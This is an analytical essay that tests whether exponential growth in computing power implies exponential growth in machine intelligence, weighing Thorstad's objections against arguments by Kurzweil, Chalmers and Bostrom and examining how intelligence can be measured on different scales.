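# Does exponential growth in computing power imply exponential growth in intelligence?

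## The inference from faster computers to smarter machines

Computing power, or compute, is the number of elementary operations that a computer performs. For decades, the compute that a given sum of money buys has grown exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage a year. Over the same period, machines have become much better at tasks that once required human intelligence, from playing chess to writing software. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from these trends that machine intelligence will grow as compute grows, and a few of them expect this growth to end in a technological singularity, in which machines become far more intelligent than humans.

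The inference fits into three lines:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. The intelligence of machines is proportional to their computing power.
3. Therefore the intelligence of machines grows exponentially.

The logic is sound. If two quantities are proportional, doubling one doubles the other, so both grow at the same percentage rate. Few people dispute line 1 as a description of the past, though how long it will continue to hold is less certain. Line 2 is more contested, but it is easy to accept without scrutiny because it resembles a much weaker claim, that a machine with more compute will generally be more intelligent. One can accept the weaker claim and still deny that a thousand times the compute makes a machine a thousand times as intelligent. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) denies this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that intelligence grows more slowly than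 the underlying hardware.

### How fast computing power grows

The most familiar measurement is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, almost exactly 25 doublings in fifty years. Operations per dollar, the measure that matters to buyers, have grown at a similar rate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that they have grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. For the chips that now run AI, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

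The compute used to train a single AI system has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated growth of 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. For notable models in general, no other curve it tested reliably fit better than a plain exponential. For the ten largest models at any time, the fit improved with a slowdown around 2018, after which growth was roughly 4 times a year. Epoch AI's current estimate for frontier language models, those trained with the most compute at the time, is 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

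Chips that improve by half each year cannot account for a fivefold annual rise in training compute. Higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training runs grows 3.5 times a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over 5. The fastest version of line 1 therefore depends on growing budgets. At that pace, a run costing $1 billion would have a successor five years later costing more than $500 billion. Epoch AI expects the trends behind training compute to continue through 2030, but nobody can expect spending to grow that fast for half a century, which is how long transistor counts kept multiplying.

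Better algorithms can substitute for hardware, so researchers often use a broader measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. The gain is the factor by which better methods or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, as measured by a stated test. If a new method halves the operations needed, the same amount of training compute provides twice as much effective compute.

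Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the product down to about 10 times a year. The true rate could be very different. The Epoch AI post's best guess for software progress alone is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that interval alone would mean effective compute grows by between 10 and 250 times a year.

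Limited data explain some of the spread. A more fundamental problem is that the efficiency gain may not be a single number. The post describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. An improvement like that helps more when more hardware is available, so one cannot cleanly separate the gains from hardware and efficiency and multiply them.

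However fast effective compute grows, it bears only on line 1, because it is still a measure of compute. A laboratory whose effective compute rises tenfold can train a system that would previously have needed ten times the hardware. How much more intelligent that system would be remains an open question.

### Proportional, power-law and logarithmic relations

The relation between compute and intelligence in line 2 is one of several possible relations. In a power law, output varies as compute raised to a fixed exponent, so each doubling of compute multiplies output by the same factor. If the exponent is one, the relation is proportional, or linear. In a logarithmic relation, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to output. Logarithmic relations and power laws with an exponent below one are both sublinear, meaning that output grows proportionally less than compute.

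The table lets compute double every year for ten years and follows four possible outputs.

| Year | Compute | Proportional | Square root (power of 0.5) | Power of 0.05 | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.07 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 1.19 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 | 22.6 | 1.37 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.41 | 10 |
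| Yearly change | doubles | +100% | +41% | +3.5% | +1 unit |

If compute grows exponentially, so does output that is proportional to compute, to its square root or to its 0.05 power. Each rises by a different but constant percentage a year. If compute after *t* years is 2<sup>*t*</sup> and output is compute raised to the power *a*, then output is 2<sup>*at*</sup>, which doubles every 1/*a* years. The doubling times in the three cases are therefore one, two and twenty years. If output is instead the base-2 logarithm of compute, it equals *t*. It rises by one unit a year, so its percentage growth falls from 100% in the second year to 11% in the tenth.

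Line 2 is therefore stronger than the conclusion requires. Any power law with a positive exponent would preserve exponential growth, so a critic who shows only that the relation is sublinear has not yet refuted line 3. But this helps the defender less than it seems, because exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. If intelligence grew 3.5% a year, it would rise only 41% over a decade in which compute rose a thousandfold.

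The table also shows why the question is hard to settle with data. In year five, the weak power law gives 1.19, while a straight line from 1 to 1.41 gives 1.21. With ten years of slightly noisy measurements, a researcher could hardly distinguish a power law with a small exponent from a logarithmic relation, although the two diverge widely over a long enough period.

If intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of computing power, it can still grow exponentially, but only if computing power grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For intelligence to double every year, computing power would have to square every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536.

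### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the singularity

Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years. Exponential growth accelerates only in the sense that each year's absolute gain is larger than the last. The percentage growth rate stays constant, and the quantity never becomes infinite.

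Hyperbolic growth does accelerate in percentage terms. In its simplest form, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the size already reached, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the quantity passes every finite value within two years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

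Real quantities sometimes follow a hyperbolic curve for a while. World population followed one closely enough in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbolic fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that the growth will continue, and the same caution applies to an exponential fit.

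The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad formulates it, holds that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate because they improve themselves, and that this growth will continue until it breaks the continuity of human history. Its supporters usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), is the classic statement of the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

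Computing power does not appear in that argument. It assumes that more intelligent designers build more intelligent machines, which then become the designers, so it depends on a premise about how much a designer's intelligence improves the machines it builds. Good thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and not just faster hardware.

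The inference from computing power to intelligence is an argument for rapid growth that doesn't depend on machines improving themselves, and on its own it supports a more modest conclusion. If computing power grows exponentially and intelligence is strictly proportional to it, intelligence also grows exponentially, but without a singularity in the mathematical sense. The inference still makes the singularity hypothesis more plausible because, if it holds, machine intelligence is already multiplying year after year, before any machine has begun to improve itself.

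### Who has made the inference

The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to making this inference. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treats technology as an evolutionary process whose products feed back into it. Each generation of tools helps to build the next, so speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. His simple model of computing assumes that the power of computers is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. Those two assumptions give exponential growth. When Kurzweil adds spending that itself grows exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential. He finds the same pattern in 49 historical machines, whose speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

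He then measures intelligence in the same unit. He estimates that the human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projects that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He writes that biological thinking is stuck at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second for the whole species, whereas nonbiological intelligence "is growing at a double exponential rate". In passages like this one, he assumes line 2 without arguing for it.

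Elsewhere in the essay, however, Kurzweil rejects the view that intelligence is simply calculations per second. He writes that hardware with the capacity of a brain is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, because the organization and content of the resources matter too. He expected to obtain that software largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

If computing power grew as Kurzweil's double exponential, intelligence would grow exponentially even if it rose only with the logarithm of computing power, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. Recent prices do not support the double exponential. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century implies that computing per dollar should by now more than double every year. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is a doubling every 1.7 years, slower than the pace he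 reported in 2001. The two series measure somewhat different things, but the newer one shows no sign of the speed-up he predicted.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) title one section of *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* "The exponential growth of AI model capabilities" and call the growth of training compute a key driver of recent breakthroughs. Their evidence for exponential capability growth is a separate measurement, the difficulty of the tasks that AI models complete with 80% success, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They interpret this as systems becoming more than three times as capable each year, and over 1,000 times as capable within six years if the trend holds, but add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Their argument does not depend on a premise about compute, but it does assume that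 a system that completes tasks twice as difficult is twice as capable.

Genewein and colleagues treat the inference as conditional. Capabilities will grow exponentially if they grow in proportion to effective compute, but progress will be slow if steady gains require exponentially more effective compute. They also allow for "anything in-between" and think no definitive answer is possible. They calculate that effective compute would rise by a factor of ten billion if recent trends lasted another decade. A quantity proportional to effective compute would rise by the same factor, while the square root of effective compute would rise by a factor of 100,000. Effective compute raised to the power of 0.05 would roughly triple, and its base-2 logarithm would gain 33 units, one for each doubling.

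## Thorstad's objection that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power

Thorstad argues that fifty years of computing history support the weaker of these possible relations between compute and intelligence. This argument, in section 3.5 of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is the last of his five reasons for doubting that machine intelligence will grow explosively. The other four concern growth in general. Extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence, and good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A single bottleneck can delay the whole process of self-improvement, and limits on energy, capital and the size of transistors eventually slow any technology down.

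Thorstad claims that these reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of the singularity, not that they make a singularity physically impossible. In a November 2022 working paper, he called the defenders' growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published version he calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits section 3.5 better, because in much of that section he asks for evidence that he thinks nobody has supplied.

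### Performance scores and transistor counts

Thorstad thinks a singularity can seem plausible partly because people expect intelligence to grow as fast as processing speed, memory and search depth, which have all improved rapidly. He gives two arguments that intelligence grows sublinearly.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that exponential growth in computer capacities "has led at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any measure that might plausibly correlate with intelligence. His main evidence is a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If the pattern is general, performance grows with the logarithm of computing power.

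The other argument comes from Moore's law. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes the related point that computing power improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence, although the improvement mattered a great deal.

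The 33-million-fold figure is weaker than it looks as an appeal to intuition. People have little sense of what such a ratio would mean, and if a computer of 1972 had almost no intelligence, even a moderately intelligent machine could exceed it by an enormous factor. A transistor count also describes only the chip, not the program running on it. Defenders of proportionality face a harder case if they directly measure the compute that goes into AI systems. By Epoch AI's lower estimate, training compute grew fourfold each year from 2010 to 2024, or by a factor of more than 250 million. If intelligence were strictly proportional to compute, the leading AI systems of 2024 would have been more than 250 million times as intelligent as those of 2010.

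Besides appealing to intuition, Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity hypothesis who accept the figure to specify a notion of intelligence on which an increase of this size happened. He also asks them to explain why, as the hypothesis requires, increases in that kind of intelligence would bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent agents, and why an agent a few orders of magnitude above the average human would have "impressive and godlike powers."

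A defender can more easily meet either request alone than both together. Operations per second rose by a factor of many millions, so a defender could define intelligence as operations per second. But a machine that performs a million times as many operations as another may be no better at designing machines. If a defender instead defines intelligence by what a system can achieve, it is plausibly connected with power and design ability, but there is no longer support for the claim that it grew 33-million-fold.

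In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) had already proposed an argument for an explosion that doesn't need an overall measure of intelligence. He starts from a specific ability, such as programming, and supposes that systems with more of this ability can create systems with even more. If other abilities that people care about, such as particular kinds of reasoning, increase along with programming, they will explode too. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that such a reformulation may be possible. The reformulation meets only part of his challenge, because Chalmers himself calls it a "substantive open question" how far different abilities increase together.

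Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is Thorstad's other main target, was also wary of large numbers for intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute article defending the book against a reviewer, includes a passage in which Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He writes that we would have no idea what such a system could do, since it might be less generally intelligent than a normal adult and merely have special-purpose methods for answering intelligence test questions. Bostrom thus agrees with part of Thorstad's complaint, that a very high score on some measure would not by itself establish great power.

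### Replies that Thorstad anticipates

A defender could object that chess ratings and weather forecasts are imperfect measures of intelligence. Thorstad agrees and invites defenders to suggest other measures that show consistent exponential growth, but says nobody has yet offered a plausible one. He mentions François Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and to test it with a collection of abstract puzzles. A percentage score on such a test could not settle whether intelligence grows exponentially, because it cannot exceed 100 however capable the system becomes. Since Thorstad wrote, researchers have proposed a more serious candidate, time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete and have so far grown exponentially.

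Another possible reply is that performance rises slowly because each improvement is harder than the last, not because compute contributes little to intelligence. Thorstad answers that this would "merely relocate the problem, not solve it". He is right when it comes to forecasting how fast machines will improve, because progress will be slow if improvements keep getting harder, whatever the reason. His list already includes the difficulty of finding new ideas.

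The reply is stronger as a point about measurement. Suppose the last few points on some scale require far more ability than the first few. A system's ability could then grow exponentially while its score rose linearly. The linear rise would result from how the scale was built, and the same data would fit both rapid and slow growth of intelligence.

Thorstad considers a third possibility in a footnote. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as AI systems grow, and one or more such leaps might make a system superintelligent even if average progress were gradual. He accepts that sudden gains occur, but he sees no argument yet that they create a substantial probability of a singularity. A leap on one task would also be little evidence of a gain in general intelligence unless many other abilities improved with it.

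### A sublinear relation can still give exponential growth

Thorstad concludes section 3.5 by writing that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in computing capacity. He does not say how much computing power hyperbolic growth would require.

This follows for a logarithmic relation but not for a sublinear power law, under which growth is still exponential but slower. The table shows four relations applied to Thorstad's transistor figures, and its last column assumes that hardware keeps growing at the same pace.

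| Relation of intelligence to transistor count | Gain from 1972 to 2022 | Yearly growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33-million-fold | 41% | 20 years |
| Power of 0.5 | 5,700-fold | 19% | 40 years |
| Power of 0.05 | 2.4-fold | 1.7% | 400 years |
| Base-2 logarithm | 25 units added | half a unit, a falling percentage | depends on the starting value |

One can therefore reject the 33-million-fold claim and still believe that machine intelligence has been growing by 19% a year. At most, the transistor example rules out intelligence being proportional to computing power. It does not rule out the other three rows. Intuition is unlikely to help much further, because it is hard to say whether computers have become 5,700 times more intelligent, or even what observation would count against that claim.

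Thorstad's performance evidence narrows down the possible relations between computing power and intelligence more than his transistor example does. Linear gains from exponential growth in computing power fit the logarithmic relation in the last row, and his conclusion is correct for that relation. His mistake is to state the conclusion for every sublinear relation, when his evidence, taken at face value, supports only the logarithmic one. The mistake makes little practical difference when the exponent is small. Growth of 1.7% a year is slightly slower than the 2% rate he uses elsewhere to show how far exponential growth can be from an explosion. With an exponent of 0.5, however, intelligence would double every four years even if hardware progress didn't accelerate.

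Taking the performance evidence at face value also means treating the units of each score as units of intelligence. Chalmers points out that for any intelligence measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Conversely, using a linearly rising score as an exponent produces a measure that rises exponentially. This would technically meet Thorstad's request for an exponentially growing measure, but it would convince nobody without an independent reason to prefer the new units. Chalmers addresses the problem by considering only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive comparisons of intelligence.

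### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Thorstad's objection has to apply to the arguments that philosophers have actually made for a singularity, the most explicit of which is Chalmers's. Chalmers adopts Good's argument about machines that design better machines and identifies the assumption it depends on, which he calls a proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

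He also states the thesis formally. Let *G* be a system's level of some ability and *G*′ the highest level of that ability it can give to a system it creates. If system *a* has more of the ability than system *b*, then *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) must be at least as large as *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*). A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its makers must therefore be able to build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. 49 such steps are enough to reach 100 times human intelligence, one of the thresholds for superintelligence that Chalmers considers.

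Without proportionality, the process can stop early. As an example of diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

The thesis relates the intelligence of a designer to the intelligence of what it can design, and does not mention computing power. Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are independent, so that making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. He says that a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster processors, could occur without an intelligence explosion. On when human-level AI will arrive, he writes that software is the biggest bottleneck and that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide here".

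Hardware plays a smaller part in Chalmers's argument. He expects machines beyond human level to run on hardware much faster than the brain, which would shorten the time between generations. He also says that if returns to intelligence diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Neither point depends on intelligence being proportional to compute, so evidence that it isn't does not directly contradict him.

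Other defenders also avoid that assumption. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) say they do not assume that Moore's law will continue or that hardware determines progress in software. More recently, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that become much more capable through better software on existing chips.

Thorstad's detailed reply to Chalmers relies mostly on other objections. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by suggesting that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, taken from the very beginning of computing, before designers had used up the easy improvements. He adds that defenders need the thesis to hold over a long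 series of improvements. Chalmers allows that the thesis might hold only for certain systems and a limited number of generations, but in his 10% example that number is still 49.

Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing an intelligent machine. Chalmers could answer by speaking only of design ability, as his reformulated argument permits. But the example would then have to show that Turing's machines were themselves good designers, and it is doubtful that they could design anything. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his achievement is a reason to think he was much better.

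These criticisms succeed against the Turing example, but they would succeed even if intelligence were strictly proportional to compute. They leave the proportionality thesis with little evidence but do not show that it is false. Chalmers is fairly cautious about the thesis, finding "some plausibility" in it and calling diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He and Thorstad disagree largely about how confident one should be with so little evidence.

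### Bostrom's appeal to an 18-month doubling

Bostrom's argument comes closer to a claim about hardware. He proposes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. He supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he calls "roughly in line with historical improvement rates from Moore's law combined with software advances".

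If constant effort produces regular doublings, recalcitrance must be falling. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves every time. Bostrom then supposes that this pattern continues after the system takes over its own improvement. The system supplies more effort as it becomes more capable, while each unit of improvement takes less effort, so its growth is hyperbolic.

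Thorstad argues that Bostrom misreads history in two ways. First, machine intelligence did not double when transistor counts did, because intelligence grows sublinearly in hardware. Second, the research effort was not constant. Economists estimate that the effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising strongly, and that under Bostrom's own model this would not produce even exponential growth.

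Bostrom's chapter makes weaker claims than this criticism suggests. The doubling is part of a hypothetical scenario, and MIRI notes that he describes his equations as "intended for illustration only". He writes that the system's "capacity" doubles, and once it has grown a thousandfold, he calls the result speed superintelligence, meaning a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. Speed can rise in proportion to hardware even if the quality of thought does not. He also says that extra computers would let a human-level system run faster or in more copies, but that using them to improve the quality of its thinking is "less straightforward". Still, he uses the historical rate to make the scenario look realistic, and the eighteenfold rise in effort counts against that use however one defines capacity.

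Thorstad's claim that recalcitrance has been rising is true if one measures it per doubling, but Bostrom's model requires measuring it per unit of capacity, and by that measure it fell, though less quickly than Bostrom supposed. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period took 18 times as much effort as one at the beginning but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000.

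Converting transistor counts into intelligence can change this result. If intelligence is proportional to the square root of the transistor count, it rose about 1,700-fold over those years, and the effort per added unit fell by a factor of about 96. With an exponent of 0.05, intelligence only doubled and the effort per unit rose more than eightfold. With a logarithmic relation, the effort per unit rose eighteenfold. Recalcitrance rose, as Thorstad claims, only if intelligence grows more slowly than the transistor count raised to a power of about 0.19, so sublinear growth alone does not show that he is right. The calculation also covers only chips, not the software advances that Bostrom mentions.

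Bostrom does rely on hardware growth for a separate point. He expects recalcitrance to be low around human level partly because a successful project could quickly buy more computers, and because enough computing power might already exist to run vast numbers of copies. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks Bostrom gives it too much weight, since decades of rapid hardware growth have not produced astronomical gains in intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, makes a similar criticism. According to that discussion, idle hardware offers a one-off gain that developers have probably used up already, and continued hardware growth would benefit every software project equally. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff would then depend on an enormous increase in design effort.

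Bostrom's older paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, uses Moore's law in yet another way. It estimates the computing capacity of a human brain and extrapolates processor speeds to predict when machines will match it. The argument treats compute as a requirement machines must meet. It makes no assumption about how much more intelligent a machine becomes when its compute doubles, so the sublinear relation is no objection to it.

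### Sublinear returns inside a self-improvement loop

In a footnote, Thorstad applies his objection to scaling laws, the formulas researchers fit to the errors of AI models trained with different amounts of compute and data. He notes that these formulas are power laws whose usual exponents fall short even of the proportionality Chalmers needs. He adds that most scaling-law researchers doubt that current growth trends will continue, and that in leading versions of the formulas, a shortage of one input can limit the benefit from the others.

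As it stands, the footnote compares two different relations. Scaling laws relate a model's training inputs to its error, while Chalmers's thesis relates a designer's intelligence to its successor's. But the objection becomes a good one if we assume that each machine improves its successor by supplying compute in proportion to its own intelligence. Suppose intelligence is proportional to the square root of compute. A machine that is 10% more intelligent then supplies 10% more compute, which makes its successor only 4.9% more intelligent. The next gain is about 2.4%, and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. If the exponent is 0.05 instead of 0.5, it levels off less than 11% above.

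A power law is therefore enough to stop growth in this loop, because each increase in compute depends on the intelligence that the previous increase produced, and each round adds less than the last. A power law would not stop growth if companies and chip factories kept increasing compute by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how intelligent the machines were. The part of Thorstad's objection that holds for power laws as well as logarithmic relations is the part that applies to recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of the singularity hypothesis.

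Better software does not necessarily avoid the problem. If an improved algorithm works like extra compute, its benefit is subject to the same sublinear relation. For intelligence to keep growing by 10% per generation, each generation would have to increase effective compute by 21% if the exponent is 0.5, or multiply it by 6.7 if the exponent is 0.05. With a small exponent, proportionality in Chalmers's sense can hold only if slightly more intelligent designers achieve much larger gains in effective compute.

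That is less demanding if the designers have longer to work. The calculation counts only one contribution from each generation, whereas real research teams keep making improvements. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which means it already rises 6.7-fold in about ten months. But much of that growth comes from larger budgets, which a more intelligent machine would not bring about merely by being a better designer.

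## What it would mean for intelligence to grow exponentially

To say that a machine's intelligence doubled, or grew by 10%, is to treat intelligence as a quantity like length or weight. Most ways of measuring intelligence don't support such statements. Some don't even support the claim that intelligence has grown linearly, a claim that Thorstad's objection relies on.

### Scales that rank and scales that measure

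*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the usual classification of scales, which groups them by how much one can change their numbers without losing the information they carry. Stevens, a psychologist, was responding to a British scientific committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation and had failed to agree.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the minerals in the same order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so one can convert between them by multiplying by one constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or temperature in kelvin,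 has a true zero, so one can change only its unit.

"Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale. Celsius is not a ratio scale: 20°C and 10°C are the same temperatures as 68°F and 50°F, or 293 K and 283 K. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so it also needs a ratio scale. Linear growth is growth by a constant amount, so it needs at least an interval scale. An ordinal scale supports neither claim. Suppose we can only rank the best machines of five successive years. Any scores that preserve the ranking are then equally correct. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 make progress look linear, scores of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 make it look exponential, and scores of 50, 75, 88, 94 and 97 make it look nearly finished.

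Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they "try to approximate interval scales". He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because people differ little in most psychological attributes compared with the amount everyone has. That reasoning doesn't apply to machines, because the first computer programs had almost no intelligence on any definition. Whether machine intelligence has since grown by a modest or an enormous percentage depends largely on where we put zero.

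Even ranking machines can be difficult. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a capability scale assumes transitivity, which means that whenever model A outranks model B and B outranks model C, A must also outrank C. Counting wins across different tasks can violate this. With three models and three tasks, A can beat B on two tasks, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says that even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would remain very unclear how to assign numbers to the systems in it.

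### The same chess results as points and as odds

Chess has an unusually good scale for measuring skill, the Elo rating. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10<sup>*D*/400</sup> to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or masters. Ratings form an interval scale, because adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change any predictions.

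Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that chess programs gain 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The table applies this estimate to a program that receives more and more compute and plays against its original version.

| Compute | Rating gain | Odds against the original | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
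| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points to the rating, so the rating is linear in the logarithm of compute. The same increase multiplies the odds by 10<sup>242/400</sup>, or about 4, so the odds follow a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.6. If compute doubled every two years, the rating would rise by 73 points every two years, while the odds would grow by 23% a year and double every 3.3 years. The expected score would gradually approach 100%.

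Thorstad claims that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance. In chess, this is thus true only if performance is measured by ratings rather than by the odds of winning. Thompson and colleagues contrast their results with the power laws that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs, but their chess result is itself a power law when measured in odds.

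Odds are arguably the better measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the Elo rating as the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Strength has a true zero, which a player who never wins would have.

However, a ratio scale for odds isn't necessarily a ratio scale for skill. Suppose we squared every player's strength and set the odds equal to the square root of the ratio of the new strengths. Every prediction would stay the same, but the exponent would be 1.2 instead of 0.6, and "strength" would grow faster than compute. Odds also depend on the format of the contest. If we ignore draws, a player with odds of 4 to 1 in a single game has odds of about 16 to 1 in a best-of-five match, even though the player's skill is the same.

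### IQ and item response theory

An IQ score is a rank within a human population, expressed as a position on a bell curve. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points. A score of 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2%, and a score of 160 in the top one in 30,000. Psychologists could move the average to zero without losing any information, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

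The highest-ranked of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and much higher scores don't correspond to any human rank. Bostrom's imaginary IQ of 6,455, for example, is more than 400 standard deviations above the average. An estimate of how many IQ points a tenfold increase in compute adds relates compute to human ranks, so we can't extrapolate it far beyond them.

Item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, goes further by placing test takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>), an S-shaped logistic curve. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, so the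 method works like an Elo rating with questions as the opponents. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* accordingly uses such a score as its example of an interval scale for AI.

Researchers now use related methods to combine many AI benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of Epoch AI's capabilities index, estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Estimated capability has risen linearly over time, and this trend is not built into the method, which uses no information about dates or compute. On a logistic scale, a linear rise would mean that the odds of success on a task of fixed difficulty rose exponentially, so the same data can be described as linear or exponential progress.

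*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services on a capability score of this type. The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary, and neither affects the index. An arbitrary origin doesn't matter when a calculation uses only the differences between models' scores, but it would make the claim that a model's capability had doubled meaningless.

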